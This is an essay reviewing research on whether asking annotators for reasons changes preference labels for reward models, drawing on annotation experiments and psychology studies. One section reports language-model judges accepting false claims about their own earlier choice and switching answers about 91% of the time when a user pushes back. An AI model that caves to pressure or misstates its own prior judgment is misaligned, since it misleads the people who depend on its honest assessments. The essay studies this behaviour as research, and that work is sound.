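The same annotators can judge the same answers differently when the rating format changes. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 annotators judge 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dataset. The annotators scored each answer separately from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, looked at both answers together and chose the better one or neither.

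If the higher score counts as a preference, annotators' scores matched their own side-by-side choices only 60% of the time. Two different people comparing the same pair side by side agreed 59% of the time, though the gap is wider after correcting for chance (a kappa of 0.50 for the same person and 0.40 for different people). Most mismatches were mild, with the annotator having a preference in one format but not the other in 28% of cases. In 12%, the preference reversed.

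*Peering Through Preferences* found a mismatch between scores and choices in 58% of 500 human comparisons, mostly where annotators thought the answers were close in quality. In some cases, people gave the denser answer a higher score but chose the more accurate one when they saw the two together. This fits the idea from the road-safety study that choosing draws people towards the most important attribute. A reward model might therefore learn to value density if trained on the scores but accuracy if trained on the choices.

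Developers usually prefer side-by-side choices because they expect them to be more reliable, but the evidence is mixed. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no clear advantage in agreement. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018), people who judged translations agreed with their own earlier verdicts somewhat more when comparing pairs (alpha 0.51) than when using a five-point scale (0.40), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), however, five experts judged the same paintings both ways, and their rankings agreed more when they came from pairwise choices.

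This complicates any test of whether reasons change labels. A form that asks annotators to comment on each answer in turn before choosing could make the comparison more like two separate ratings. The labels might then change because of the layout. Asking for one sentence on how the answers differ might not have the same effect.

### Explaining a choice they didn't make

If unexplained labels are this unsteady, written reasons might at least help developers decide which labels to trust. Wu's experiment with swapped answers tests whether reasons written after a choice can do this.

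Fifty people recruited online each judged 20 pairs of replies from Anthropic's dataset. For each pair, they read the conversation and picked the better of the two replies, which were shown side by side. After half of these choices, they saw a new page with a single reply, under a heading that identified it as the one they had selected, and were asked to justify choosing it. On four of those ten pages, the reply was the one they had rejected. The page had no other label, and they couldn't look back at the pair.

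That produced 200 swaps. Participants objected to 18 of them, and 39 of the 50 people objected to none of their four. One participant, comparing explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star, chose the reply that linked the name to Venus. The page then swapped in the other reply, which stated that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

It would be easy to conclude from this that people will defend anything. The full breakdown is less bleak:

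| What the explanation referred to | Share of the 200 swaps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 9% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| The reply the person had really chosen | 34.5% | More detail about Columbus's aims, which only the chosen reply gave |
| The substituted reply | 21% | A clear list of steps, which only the substitute had |
| Neither reply in particular | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

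Only about a fifth of the explanations clearly defended the rejected reply. More described the reply the person had chosen, even though the rejected one was on the screen. Wu interprets this as memory without awareness. The participants may instead have decided while reading the pair and not reread the reply on the next page. Either way, those explanations contain information about the choice.

Reasons written after a label is chosen can catch some recording errors, but they are a weak check. Suppose a bug recorded the wrong answer for some of a developer's labels and showed that answer on the explanation page. Annotators would report about 9% of the errors. Checking each explanation against both answers might expose another third, because those reasons would fit the answer the annotator actually chose. The remaining explanations would be too vague to help or would support the wrong label.

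The 91% figure also includes people who noticed something. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant wrote that this wasn't the reply they had picked, so someone who only criticised the reply counted as having missed the swap. Nine people who never objected during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu argues that unspoken suspicion makes no difference to a company that records only labels. The label would be the same, but a button marked "I didn't choose this" might have caught some of those cases with little extra effort.

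Many participants may not have cared much which reply won, since they agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. In earlier experiments that Wu cites, people missed 87% of swaps between photographs of faces, but only half to two-thirds of reversals of their own moral or political views. Annotators might therefore be more likely to notice a swap when the replies are about abortion than when they are about the morning star.

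These results don't show that asking for a reason made the labels worse, because participants had already chosen and the swap didn't alter the choice. In some earlier studies, people who defended a swapped face or a reversed political opinion later shifted towards it, but Wu didn't test whether annotators' later choices did the same. The experiment had no group that never had to justify a choice, so it can't show whether people choose differently when they expect to explain themselves. Wu notes that writing a reason could make people more likely to spot a swap, because they engage with the text, or less likely, because they feel obliged to produce an answer. Ordinary annotation also rarely involves deception, and professional platforms often keep both replies on screen.

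Some researchers record people's preferences before asking for details, to reduce the risk that explaining will affect the choice. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), people compared recordings of synthetic speech in Indian languages. They had to submit an overall preference before the form revealed six more specific questions, and they couldn't change it afterward. They could still answer those questions in a way that justified their preference, and after the first few pairs they knew which questions to expect.

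### Replacing the annotators with models

Developers who distrust human annotators can have language models judge answers instead, so Wu ran a similar test on fifteen models, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o-mini. Each model chose between two replies and gave its reasoning. Wu then calmly told the model it had chosen the other reply and asked it to elaborate. Nine models almost always corrected the mistake. The other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time.

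When Wu had the models first give only a choice, without reasons, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false attribution 52% of the time, up from 1.5%. Three other models also became significantly more likely to accept it, while six still rejected it almost every time. A model that has written reasons can check the claim against them. The human participants couldn't do this because they had written nothing before the swap. Showing annotators the notes they made while choosing might help them in the same way, but Wu didn't test this.

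The models did much worse under pressure. When the follow-up message correctly stated which reply they had chosen but expressed a strong preference for the other one and told them to reconsider, the typical model switched about 91% of the time. Having a reason on record helped some models recall their choice, but it didn't stop them from changing it.

### What wrong labels do to a reward model

In Wu's label-flipping experiment, described earlier, the average score gap halved once about 16% of labels were swapped for one reward model and 33% for the other. The first had 86 million parameters and the second 2 billion, and both trained on about 161,000 pairs. Accuracy on untouched test pairs fell much more slowly than the score gap. These are the results for the smaller model:

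| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy, percentage points | Test pairs ranked differently from the clean model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 44% |

Randomly swapped labels can shrink the score gap between two answers without changing accuracy, because accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer answer A, which gives a fitted gap of ln(90/10), or 2.20. If someone swaps 30% of the labels at random, 66% of them still favour A. The gap shrinks to 0.66, but A still scores higher. If every gap shrank by the same proportion, a developer could undo the damage by lowering β, the weight of the drift penalty.

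In practice the damage was messier. With 30% of labels swapped, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.29, so the smaller model was relying more on length, a crude cue. Wu also had the reward models pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and graded the picks with the clean reward model. With half the labels swapped, the picks were no better than random. The damaged model's own scores for its picks still rose as it got more answers to choose from, so a developer watching those scores would have thought the model was working.

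Production reward models are usually much bigger, and the larger of Wu's two models tolerated more errors. But Wu estimates that 10% to 15% of the dataset's labels were wrong before any were swapped.

The experiment can't show what asking for reasons would do, because its swaps were random and made candid answers lose about as often as they made them win. A request for reasons would be more likely to push one kind of label in one direction, as when ten annotators in a hundred abandon the candid advice about the café. That could reverse a ranking long before a tenth of the whole dataset had changed. If candid advice made up only a small part of the test set, overall accuracy would hardly change, so a developer would have to check the scores for candid and cautious answers separately to notice the problem.

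## Laboratory experiments on thinking about reasons

Wu's participants explained choices they had already made. To learn whether reasons change a choice, researchers have to randomly assign some people to think about reasons before they judge. Psychologists ran such experiments long before chatbots existed, and the best-known one used strawberry jam.

### Jams and courses

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 college students' opinions of five jams with experts' ratings. The experts had ranked the jams 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 45th, according to Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel, who prepared a teaching video about the experiment. After tasting the jams, half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. The other half wrote about why they chose their university major, which kept them busy without making them think about jam. Then all the students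 rated the jams.

The control group put the jams in roughly the same order as the experts. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, from a book by the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks, gives the correlation as 0.55, where 1 would be a perfect match. Among the students who had analysed their reasons, it was only 0.11, which is close to no relationship.

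In a second study, 243 students chose between college courses. Some analysed the reasons for their preferences, while others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than the control group's did. Wilson and Schooler think analysing reasons drew people's attention to poor criteria, while evaluating every attribute made good and bad courses seem more alike. Some annotation forms ask for separate scores on accuracy, clarity and so on before an overall verdict, which is closer to evaluating every attribute than to analysing reasons. If this has the same effect on annotators, the gaps between answers' scores would shrink even where their ranking stayed the same.

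In *Thinking too much or too little?*, Tordesillas and Chaiken (1999) reran the course study with some changes. Students who reflected on their decisions processed less of the information and were generally worse at telling important details from unimportant ones. They also reported that they hadn't weighted the information as they should have. So they probably hadn't found a better way of choosing than the experts had.

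Still, there is no obvious reason students should agree with experts about jam, since someone who enjoys a jam that professionals rank 45th hasn't made a mistake. In Coyne's terms, a student choosing breakfast isn't standing in for a panel of tasters, although an annotator may well be standing in for a company's designers. Wilson later conceded the point about jam and looked instead at whether people were still happy with their choice a few weeks later, a standard that didn't depend on experts.

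### Living with the choice

For that experiment, published in 1993 as *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues recruited 43 women at the University of Virginia and showed each of them five posters. Two were of paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as one of a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Women in the reasons group wrote about why they liked or disliked each poster, while the control group wrote about their studies and career plans. The experimenter told the reasons group that nobody needed their notes, then put the notes in the bin. Everyone then rated the posters anonymously on a nine-point scale.

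| Poster | Average rating, control group | Average rating, reasons group |
|---|---|---|
| Monet | 7.48 | 6.59 |
| Van Gogh | 6.62 | 5.50 |
| Cartoon of animals in a balloon | 3.88 | 6.17 |
| Cat on a rope | 4.00 | 5.39 |
| Cat at a fence | 3.76 | 4.83 |

The experimenter then said that the study was over and that, as a surprise, each participant could take a poster home. She left the room while they chose. In the control group, 20 of 21 women took one of the paintings, compared with 14 of 22 in the reasons group.

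This experiment is close to the direct test of annotation described earlier, because nobody used the explanations for anything. If a reward model learned from these choices, with each treated as a vote for a painting or a joke, asking for reasons would reduce the fitted gap between the two from ln(20/1), about 3.0, to ln(14/8), about 0.56. Paintings would still score higher, but a modest bonus for some other quality could now outweigh their advantage. In the ratings, one preference did reverse, with the Van Gogh falling behind the balloon cartoon.

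About 25 days later, a caller who didn't know the group assignments reached 40 of the women. She asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it over the summer, how much they liked it, and what price they would sell it for. On a combined scale with the overall average at zero, the control group scored 0.26 and the reasons group −0.26 (p = 0.02). The reasons group had initially liked their chosen posters at least as much as the control group did, so they seem to have come to like them less over time.

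Wilson and colleagues believe that the women's usual way of looking at pictures returned once they stopped thinking about reasons. Consistent with this, satisfaction was lowest among women who had analysed their reasons and taken a humorous poster, though only six of them answered the follow-up. But women who had analysed their reasons and taken a painting were also less satisfied than women in the control group who had taken a painting (−0.10 against 0.23). The theory doesn't predict this, because women who still took a painting after analysing their reasons had apparently kept their original taste. Writing down a picture's faults may have made them harder to ignore, or, with so few participants, the difference may be due to chance.

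Either way, the experiment gives developers a way to judge labels without an expert. They could ask annotators weeks later which answer they now prefer, and check whether explained or unexplained labels matched those later preferences more often. This test would be weaker than the one with posters, because annotators never have to follow the café advice.

### Qualities that are easy to put into words

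Wilson and colleagues explain the change with the example of someone who likes a Monet on sight. When asked why, the person looks for something to say and notices that some of the colours aren't very pleasing and that a haystack is a dull subject. These points are easy to put into words and sound sensible, although they had little to do with the first reaction. They imply that the painting isn't much good, so the person adopts that view, at least for a while.

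The women's notes fit this account. On average, they gave 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it, even though women in the control group mostly disliked these posters. Their reasons about the paintings were more evenly balanced, with 1.59 for liking each one and 1.20 for disliking it. The more favourable a woman's reasons were, the higher her later ratings, with a correlation of 0.93.

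Slovic's road-safety study suggested that requiring reasons would favour the most important attribute. Wilson's mechanism instead favours whatever is easy to say, even if it hardly matters. The two predictions agree when annotators compare a correct answer with an incorrect one, since accuracy is both important and easy to name. They disagree when annotators compare a reply to a grieving user that sounds kind with one that sounds like a form letter but has clearer headings, because the kindness is more important but the headings are easier to name.

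Analysing reasons seems to affect people less when they know more about the subject. Among women who had taken few art courses, average satisfaction was 0.21 in the control group and −0.54 in the reasons group. Among those who had taken more, it was 0.14 and −0.02. This difference in effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.14), but an earlier study of political opinions found the same pattern. People who knew little about politics changed their attitudes after analysing their reasons, while well-informed people didn't. Wilson and colleagues suggest that knowledgeable people's beliefs mostly support the same attitude, so it doesn't matter much which ones come to mind.

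Newell and Shanks object to the popular conclusion that thinking too much is bad for decisions. They point out that the jam tasters may have matched their ratings to their reasons to look consistent. Most tasters also sampled all five jams before writing anything, so they may have struggled to remember the flavours. In an early version of the experiment, five people gave reasons straight after each jam, and their ratings agreed with the experts' more closely. Newell and Shanks acknowledge that five people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

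In the poster study, the posters stayed in view while the women wrote, so forgetting can't explain the change. The women also rated the posters anonymously and chose one unobserved, after seeing their notes thrown away, so they had little reason to try to appear consistent to others. They may still have wanted to be consistent for their own sake, which would be enough to change an annotator's label.

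Preferences about jam may also be unusually easy to change. In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and Tärning (2010) secretly swapped the jams and teas people had chosen, and people noticed no more than a third of the time. If preferences between jams are that weak, an experiment on them can't show much about firmly held preferences. The jam and poster studies had only about twenty to twenty-five people in each group, so the true effects could be much smaller than the published ones.

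### Separating rules from consequences

Moral judgments are closer to what annotators do when they decide whether an answer is too harsh or too dangerous. Psychologists have mostly studied these judgments with the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. Gawronski, Ng and Dale explain in *Moral-Dilemma Judgments* that the answers are hard to interpret because people can give the same answer for different reasons. Someone who would divert the trolley may care about saving the most lives or may just not mind killing, while someone who wouldn't may be following the rule against killing or may prefer not to act.

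The CNI model separates these motives by using four versions of each story, which vary whether a moral rule forbids or requires the act and whether the act does more good or more harm. The model treats each answer as the outcome of up to three steps. With probability C, the person answers based on consequences. If they don't, they follow moral norms with probability N. If they do neither, they follow a general preference, choosing inaction with probability I and action otherwise. The steps are a way of doing the calculation, and the model fits just as well with norms before consequences, although the estimates change.

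Suppose a rule forbids an act that would do more good than harm. People can accept the act because consequences decided, or because neither consequences nor norms did and they leaned towards action. So

P(act) = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

With invented values of C = 0.2 and I = 0.5, raising N from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers the probability from 0.52 to 0.44. The other versions work similarly:

| Version of the story | Accept the act if N = 0.2 | Accept the act if N = 0.4 |
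|---|---|---|
| A rule forbids it, and it does more good than harm | 52% | 44% |
| A rule forbids it, and it does more harm than good | 32% | 24% |
| A rule requires it, and it does more good than harm | 68% | 76% |
| A rule requires it, and it does more harm than good | 48% | 56% |

A stronger preference for inaction would instead have lowered all four figures. Researchers who used only the version at the top of the table, which is structured like the trolley problem, couldn't tell the two changes apart.

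### Reasons before a moral judgment

Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023), in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, used this model in three experiments. Participants read 48 dilemmas (12 realistic stories in four versions each) and decided whether the act was acceptable. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to think about reasons that would justify their answers, and told them they would have to explain themselves at the end. They told others to trust their gut and that they wouldn't have to explain anything. The third experiment added a group who took a moment to think about their gut reactions but didn't have to explain them.

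The table gives the estimated value of N for each group. Effect size is Cohen's d, the difference between groups measured in standard deviations. By a common convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Participants | N, comparison group | N, reasons group | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 165 American online workers | 0.40 (gut) | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| 249 American undergraduates | 0.56 (gut) | 0.62 | 0.36 |
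| 503 British online workers, all three groups | 0.61 (gut) | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| The same British experiment | 0.59 (thinking about gut reactions) | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| All 917 people combined | 0.56 (no reasons) | 0.61 | 0.31 |

Thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms in every experiment. It had no reliable effect on their sensitivity to consequences or on their general preference for inaction, which fell slightly among the American online workers and rose among the undergraduates. If people only look for reasons after reaching a verdict, as Haidt thinks they usually do, their sensitivity to norms shouldn't have changed.

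Extra time doesn't seem to be the explanation either. In the British experiment, all three groups averaged about 27 or 28 seconds per dilemma. Thinking about gut reactions had no significant effect compared with following them, so pausing wasn't enough. This is some evidence against the conjecture in *e-ViL* that having to explain themselves changes people's judgments by making them pay more attention. But time is a rough measure of attention, and Ng and colleagues didn't check what people were thinking about. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research with the CNI model, links greater reflection in general to more sensitivity to both norms and consequences.

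The effect on answers was small. In the combined data, people who thought about reasons accepted 4.71 of the 12 acts that were forbidden but beneficial, and everyone else accepted 4.93. The shifts on the other three versions were about the same size, each in the direction the norm favoured. Together, the four shifts amount to roughly one answer in 48. The model can detect this because the shifts form a consistent pattern across all four versions. On the trolley-like dilemmas alone, the difference wasn't statistically significant.

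The effect was much smaller, though still in the same direction, when the researchers left out five stories with possible design problems or calculated N with a different method. The instructions also told the gut group to follow their first reaction. Ordinary annotators don't get that instruction, so the difference between requiring reasons and giving no instructions on how to decide could be even smaller.

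Ng and colleagues offer two explanations for the result. Looking for reasons may lead people to think harder about moral principles, for example by asking what would happen if everyone broke a rule, or it may lead them to choose answers that will make a good impression on whoever hears the explanation. Research reviewed by Gawronski and colleagues supports the social explanation, because people who refuse to sacrifice one person for several generally seem warmer and more moral, while those who accept the sacrifice seem more competent. The experiments can't separate the two explanations, since everyone who thought about reasons also expected to explain some answers to the researchers.

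If giving reasons makes annotators think harder about principles, their new labels may be closer to what they would endorse on reflection. But if it makes them manage their reputations, a reward model would learn what they are comfortable defending to the company that pays them.

### Reasons after a moral judgment

Reasons seem to influence people less once they have committed to an answer. In *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) had people choose between two options in moral dilemmas, examine reasons for the option they had picked, for the other option, or for both, and then choose again. People who saw only opposing reasons switched more often than people who saw only supporting ones, but the effects were consistently small, and most people kept their first answer whatever reasons they saw. Participants also rated reasons for their own choice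 more favourably.

Timing is the most obvious way to reconcile this with Ng's experiments. People can let a reason influence a decision they are still making, but once they have decided, they have a position to defend. If so, annotation forms that ask for the label before the explanation collect reasons when they are least useful for changing the label.

The studies also differ in ways other than timing. Stanley and colleagues showed people reasons, whereas Ng's participants had to think of their own. Stanley's team also counted how many individuals reversed a decision, while Ng's compared the averages of separate groups. The average shift in Ng's study was only one answer in 48, so if the team had been able to see what each person would have answered without thinking about reasons, they too might have reported that reasons seldom change a moral judgment. A proper test of the timing explanation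 would use the same dilemmas throughout and randomly vary only whether people gave their reasons before or after choosing.

Longer exposure to arguments can have a larger, or at least different, effect. *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition* (2023) compared students taking a moral philosophy course with students taking other courses. The philosophy course changed students' views on issues such as abortion and eating meat because they relied less on intuition, not because they deliberated more. Deliberation was associated with greater confidence in a judgment rather than with a different judgment.

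A course exposes students to other people's arguments as well as their own, so it is very different from asking annotators to type their reasons into a text box. If the students chose their courses, as students usually do, the groups may also have differed from the start. But the link with confidence could matter for training. Many annotation forms ask how much better the chosen answer is, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used only clear preferences for training. If deliberation leads annotators to change "slightly better" to "much better", more close calls would pass that kind of filter, even if no one changed which answer they preferred.

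### Expecting to explain

Annotators who know that a form requires explanations write them after choosing, just as Stanley's participants considered their reasons after choosing. But like Ng's participants, they expect to explain their choice while they are making it. Psychologists who study this expectation call it accountability. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, quote Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's definition of accountability as the expectation that one may have to justify oneself to others. By this definition, people are accountable once they expect that they may have to give reasons, even before they write any, so someone who gets a surprise request for reasons after deciding wasn't accountable when they made the decision.

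Researchers also distinguish between holding people accountable for their results and holding them accountable for how they reached a judgment. Requiring an explanation does the second, which has the better record. In earlier studies that Hoffmann and colleagues review, people who had to justify their process used more of the available information, including more that was irrelevant. Their accuracy improved on tasks that involved weighing separate features and adding them together, but not on a task that people may solve by remembering similar cases.

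Hoffmann's team tested this with 144 people in Berlin, who learned to estimate how poisonous cartoon bugs were from their legs, antennae, wings and spots. The features combined in a complicated way, so people did better if they compared each bug with ones they remembered. Over 250 training rounds, everyone was told the correct answer after each estimate. On 20 rounds chosen at random, one group had to explain their estimate well enough for somebody else to reproduce it. A good explanation gave them a chance of winning a €50 voucher. They didn't know in advance which rounds these would be, so they had a reason to be ready every time. A second group stated how much each feature had contributed to the estimate, and a third did neither.

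Justification made no apparent difference to accuracy. On new bugs, the average error was 6.2 points for people who had justified their estimates, 5.7 for those who had broken them down by feature and 5.5 for the control group. The data were more than five times as likely if justification had no effect on error as if it had one. People who had justified their estimates were also no more consistent when they judged the same bug again, and no more likely to switch to adding up features. Another experiment, with 110 people, used a simpler rule that should have suited anyone who added up features, but justification didn't help then either.

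Justification lowered people's confidence, but only in the rounds where they had to explain themselves. In the philosophy study, deliberation had the opposite effect. Trying to write instructions that a stranger could follow may show people how little they understand their own method, whereas deliberating about abortion may mainly give them arguments for their view. This explanation is a guess, but developers could easily test it by comparing how often annotators choose "much better" with and without a required explanation.

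The bug experiment is the most direct laboratory evidence here on whether giving reasons makes people more consistent, and it found that it did not. The experiment may have made an effect hard to find, though. People were given the correct answer after every training round, which probably taught them more than explaining could. Also, no answer about a bug was more socially acceptable than another, whereas someone who thinks about reasons in a moral dilemma may realise that one answer will sound better. If reputation explains Ng's result, requiring reasons should make the most difference on questions where annotators can guess what the reader wants to hear.

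### From jams and dilemmas to chatbot answers

None of these experiments involved training a model, and their effect sizes vary too much to provide a figure developers could plan with. On Ng's dilemmas, thinking about reasons shifted about two answers in a hundred. A shift of that size would reduce support for the candid café answer from 55% to 53%. With β at 0.1, as in the earlier example, the odds of the model giving the candid answer would fall from 7.4 to 1 to about 3.3 to 1. In the poster study, the share choosing a painting fell by 31 percentage points. A shift of that size would reduce support for the candid answer from 55% to 24%.

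These experiments are more useful for predicting where reasons will help. McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, found that explicit reasoning made people's judgments worse on an intuitive task and better on an analytic one. Sieck, discussing research on explanation in problem solving, says this kind of benefit can arise because explaining draws attention to the features that matter, so people give them more weight. Giving reasons should help annotators check whether a program runs or a sum is right, but it may make them worse at deciding which of two condolence messages sounds sincere.

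Wilson uses a can opener as an example of something people can safely think about their reasons for liking. There are only a few plausible reasons, and they are probably the true ones. Many pairs of chatbot answers are similar, especially when one answer contains a plain error. With other pairs, as with a Monet painting, the reasons for a preference are harder to put into words. A form that always requires a reason would apply to both kinds. An option such as "I prefer this one but can't say why" would let annotators keep preferences they can't explain.

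The results on knowledge suggest that the choice of annotators matters too. A doctor who explains a preference between two descriptions of a drug's side effects will probably give reasons that fit the original judgment. Someone with no medical training is more likely to pick a detail that is easy to mention and change the label to match it. Requiring reasons might therefore change labels least among specialists and most among non-specialists, whose new labels developers have the least reason to trust. Practice may not fix this, since Wilson and colleagues mention a study in which analysing reasons on four separate occasions changed people's attitudes about as much as doing so once.

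Wilson and colleagues note, however, that examining the reasons behind a feeling could be a good thing when the feeling is racial prejudice. The same process that leads people to stop liking a Monet could lead an annotator to drop a bias, such as a dislike of certain dialects. A developer looking only at how many labels had changed couldn't tell whether annotators had dropped a bias or a sound preference.

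Ng's results also suggest how thinking about reasons might change safety labels. People who did so became less willing to accept acts that directly cause harm and more willing to accept acts that prevent it, without becoming more inclined toward inaction in general. If annotators reacted the same way, they would more often reject answers that help a user hurt someone, and they would also more often reject refusals to explain how to stop severe bleeding. A developer who tracked only the model's overall refusal rate might see no change, because the first shift would produce more refusals and the second fewer.

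## Experiments that change what annotators must write or reflect on

Judging whether a web page is relevant to a search, a task used in building search engines, comes closer to having right answers than judging which jam tastes best. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020) used this task to test what happens when annotators must support each judgment with evidence. It extended a 2016 study by McDonnell and colleagues.

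### Copying out the evidence

Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid jobs, judged 700 pages on a four-point scale from "definitely not relevant" to "definitely relevant". In the standard version of the job, they only picked a label. In the rationale version, they also copied two or three sentences from the page to support it. The researchers collected five judgments of every page in each version and, ignoring the excerpts, compared the labels with an established set of expert judgments.

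| | Label only | Label and excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between workers (kappa), relevant or not | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of one worker, relevant or not | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy of a majority of five workers | 84% | 92% |
| Accuracy of one worker on a three-level scale | 47% | 64% |

About 54% of the pages were relevant, so a worker could have reached that accuracy by marking every page relevant. The workers who only picked labels beat this baseline by 11 percentage points, and those who copied excerpts beat it by 26.

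The published figures are not quite consistent, though. If single workers were right 65% of the time and majorities of five 84%, the workers must often have split three to two, and kappa could hardly have been above 0.43. The figures for the excerpt version have the same problem. But agreement and accuracy both rose on every scale the researchers used, so the direction of the effect seems more reliable than its size.

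### Care, cheating and people who leave

Kutlu and colleagues suggest that having to find evidence makes workers take more care and removes the incentive to cheat. Workers paid by the page can earn the most by clicking at random, but finding a plausible excerpt for a random answer takes about as much effort as doing the job properly, and a bad excerpt is easy to spot. Kutlu and colleagues also describe a 2012 study that asked workers to type only the first word of the sentence that settled whether a page was relevant. The accuracy of three workers' combined verdicts rose from 75% to 82% when this requirement was used with several other checks. Typing one word can't involve much reflection, so if it contributed to the gain, it probably did so by making people look at the page.

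Careless workers may also have left. People on Mechanical Turk choose their own jobs, and both versions paid five cents a page. Kutlu and colleagues acknowledge that workers who expected the excerpts to take longer may have avoided that version, abandoned it or rushed through it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that careful workers are right 90% of the time and the rest click at random, so they are right half the time. Accuracy would rise from 65% to 80% if the random clickers' share of the judgments fell from 62.5% to 25%. Their leaving could then explain the whole improvement, even if nobody judged a page more carefully.

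The researchers found that the excerpt version hadn't attracted more experienced workers, though they could check only the 43% of judgments that remained after a later data loss. With excerpts, accuracy rose from 63% to 78.5% among workers who had done at least 20 pages and from 61.5% to 74.7% among the others. Experience is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, but this check doesn't rule out a difference in how careful the workers were, since experienced workers can also be careless.

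A search company might not care which explanation is right, since it gets better labels either way, but a developer who wants to learn the public's values should, because it loses the opinions of people who leave.

Reasons in people's own words have a weaker record than excerpts. Kutlu and colleagues describe a 2017 image-labelling study in which workers justified labels that others had disagreed with, and the justifications alone didn't raise accuracy. Kutlu's team thinks free text is harder to check, which may explain the result. The workers may also have already chosen a label by the time they were asked to defend it. In *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?* (2021), where workers assessed claims about COVID-19, the more accurate judgments tended to come with text copied from a web page. But the differences were small, and the workers chose whether to copy text or write their own.

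An excerpt can show that a page is relevant but not that it is irrelevant, because the useful part might be elsewhere. Some workers entered "N/A" instead of an excerpt. Similarly, annotators comparing the two café answers could easily quote the candid answer's harshest sentence, but they couldn't quote the warning that the cautious answer left out.

Kutlu and colleagues considered requiring excerpts only for relevant pages, but decided against it because people might then have chosen "not relevant" as the easier answer. The option suggested earlier, "I prefer this one but can't say why", carries the same risk because it would be the fastest way to complete the form.

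### What a reason costs

Workers who judged at least 20 pages took almost no longer when they had to copy an excerpt, averaging 29 seconds a page instead of 27. These workers were only 8% of the total but did about half of the judging. They were slower at first, and their times fell more gradually when they had to provide excerpts. The average also excludes anyone who found the excerpts tiresome and stopped before page 20.

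Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Why*, found a much larger increase in time. They randomly assigned people to different versions of a job labelling ten film reviews as positive or negative. Highlighting the words that supported each label took about 2.5 times as long as labelling alone. When people also had to highlight words that supported the opposite label, the job took 3.8 times as long. Marking every important phrase in a review is more work than copying one passage, and ten reviews gave people little chance to speed up.

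The difference between these estimates matters because developers could spend the money on more labels instead. If a judgment with a reason costs 2.5 times as much as a plain one, two cost the same as five plain ones. In Kutlu's data, five plain judgments gave 84% accuracy, while one judgment with an excerpt gave 80% and three gave nearly 90%, so two would probably have done about as well as five plain ones. If a judgment takes 29 seconds with an excerpt and 27 without, excerpts clearly give more accuracy for the money. Kutlu and colleagues also cite a 2016 study of free-text justifications in which buying more labels gave better accuracy for the same money. But more labels won't correct a misunderstanding that annotators share, whereas a few written reasons might reveal it.

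### The same label for different reasons

Sullivan's participants agreed almost perfectly on the labels. Within every group, they were unanimous on six of the ten reviews, and alpha was at least 0.8 on the other four. Their agreement on which words supported the label was only about 0.3. Giving reasons could hardly improve labels that were already so uniform, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether giving reasons would change contested labels.

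Some of the disagreement was only about how much to highlight. Half of the people marked all of "worst movie I have seen" when they could drag the cursor across a phrase, but only 3 of 18 did when they had to click each word separately. Everyone marked "worst" in both cases. Removing dragging cut the typical share of words highlighted from 14.2% to 5.7%, whereas rewording the instructions made little difference. A model trained on these highlights would partly learn the effects of the highlighting tool.

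Explanations in people's own words show more serious differences. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) studied the reasons annotators gave when judging whether one sentence made another true, false or neither. For 16 of the 122 sentence pairs, people chose the same label for very different reasons. In one pair, a speaker complains of being sick of winter because everything looks dead, and the second sentence is "I'm so sick of summer." One annotator called the second sentence false because the speaker had been talking about winter, and another because someone who hates dead plants probably loves summer. If the speaker also hated the heat, the second annotator would have to reconsider, but the first might not.

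People can also reach different labels from the same reason. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) gives the example of an annotator who judged a statement against a text and then against an image. Both explanations depended on whether the scene could be placed in Colorado, yet the annotator chose "neutral" the first time and "contradiction" the second. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, looked for this pattern in two datasets by sorting explanations into eight types of reasoning. They measured how far four annotators' types overlapped, from 0 for none to 1 for complete overlap:

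| How the four annotators labelled the item | Overlap, VariErr dataset | Overlap, LiveNLI dataset |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Three different labels between them | 0.50 | 0.54 |

Even when the labels were as divided as possible, about half of the reasoning was of the same type. The types are broad, though. One covers any appeal to something the text doesn't mention, so two explanations of the same type may have little else in common.

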